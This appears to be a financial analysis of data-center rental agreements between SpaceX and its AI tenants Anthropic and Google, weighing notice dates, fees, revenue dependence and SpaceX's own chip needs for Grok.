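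In early 2027, the two companies depend on each other about equally. SpaceX gets over 40% of its revenue from Anthropic, and Anthropic spends about half its compute budget at SpaceX. Anthropic should gain leverage later in the year as its other data centers open. At the January and March notice dates, the companies are therefore more likely to argue about price than to end the relationship, though Anthropic could drop one of its two agreements and keep the other. A 20% discount on both agreements would cost SpaceX $7.4 billion a year.

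### If Google gave notice

Google can leave at the start of April. It has far less at stake than Anthropic because the fee is small compared with what Google spends on its own data centers. If it left too early, some Gemini Enterprise customers might face the limits that Claude users faced in the spring, but Google could move capacity from its other businesses.

Google's fee is $2.76 billion a quarter, almost exactly SpaceX's operating profit in the third quarter. If Google left, its chips would be easier to rent again than Anthropic's, because there are fewer of them and they are probably GB300s. Anthropic might take them, as it has expanded its contract repeatedly since May. That would protect SpaceX's revenue but leave it with one very large customer instead of two.

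The two customers' decisions are also connected because Google supplies Anthropic, which has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google. The faster Google builds, the less either company needs SpaceX. If Google is late, both are likely to keep renting.

### SpaceX's own need for chips

SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic, can give notice on the same terms. This is a serious risk for Anthropic, which would have 90 days to replace the capacity that accounts for about half of its compute spending.

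SpaceX has little reason to do this as long as its construction stays on schedule. Judging by their fees and the power each chip draws, the three named tenants will need about 1.2 gigawatts once SpaceX has delivered everything. SpaceX expected to have 2.5 to 3 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, which leaves 1.3 to 1.8 gigawatts for Grok, Cursor and smaller tenants. That is more than SpaceX had in total in March. Musk estimated in August that training Grok would take about 10% of the coming capacity, which would fit easily, though serving a popular model to users could take much more.

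SpaceX would also lose about $10 billion a year in rent, at the price Google pays, for every 100,000 GB300s it moved from a tenant to Grok. To justify the move on revenue alone, Grok would have to earn several times what all of SpaceX's subscriptions and data licenses were bringing in during the summer.

A construction delay is the more likely reason for SpaceX to want its chips back. If new buildings or power supplies were late while SpaceX needed a larger training run for Grok, the fastest way to get more chips would be to take back those rented to a tenant. SpaceX could start that process with Google, or under one of the Anthropic agreements, as early as January 2027.
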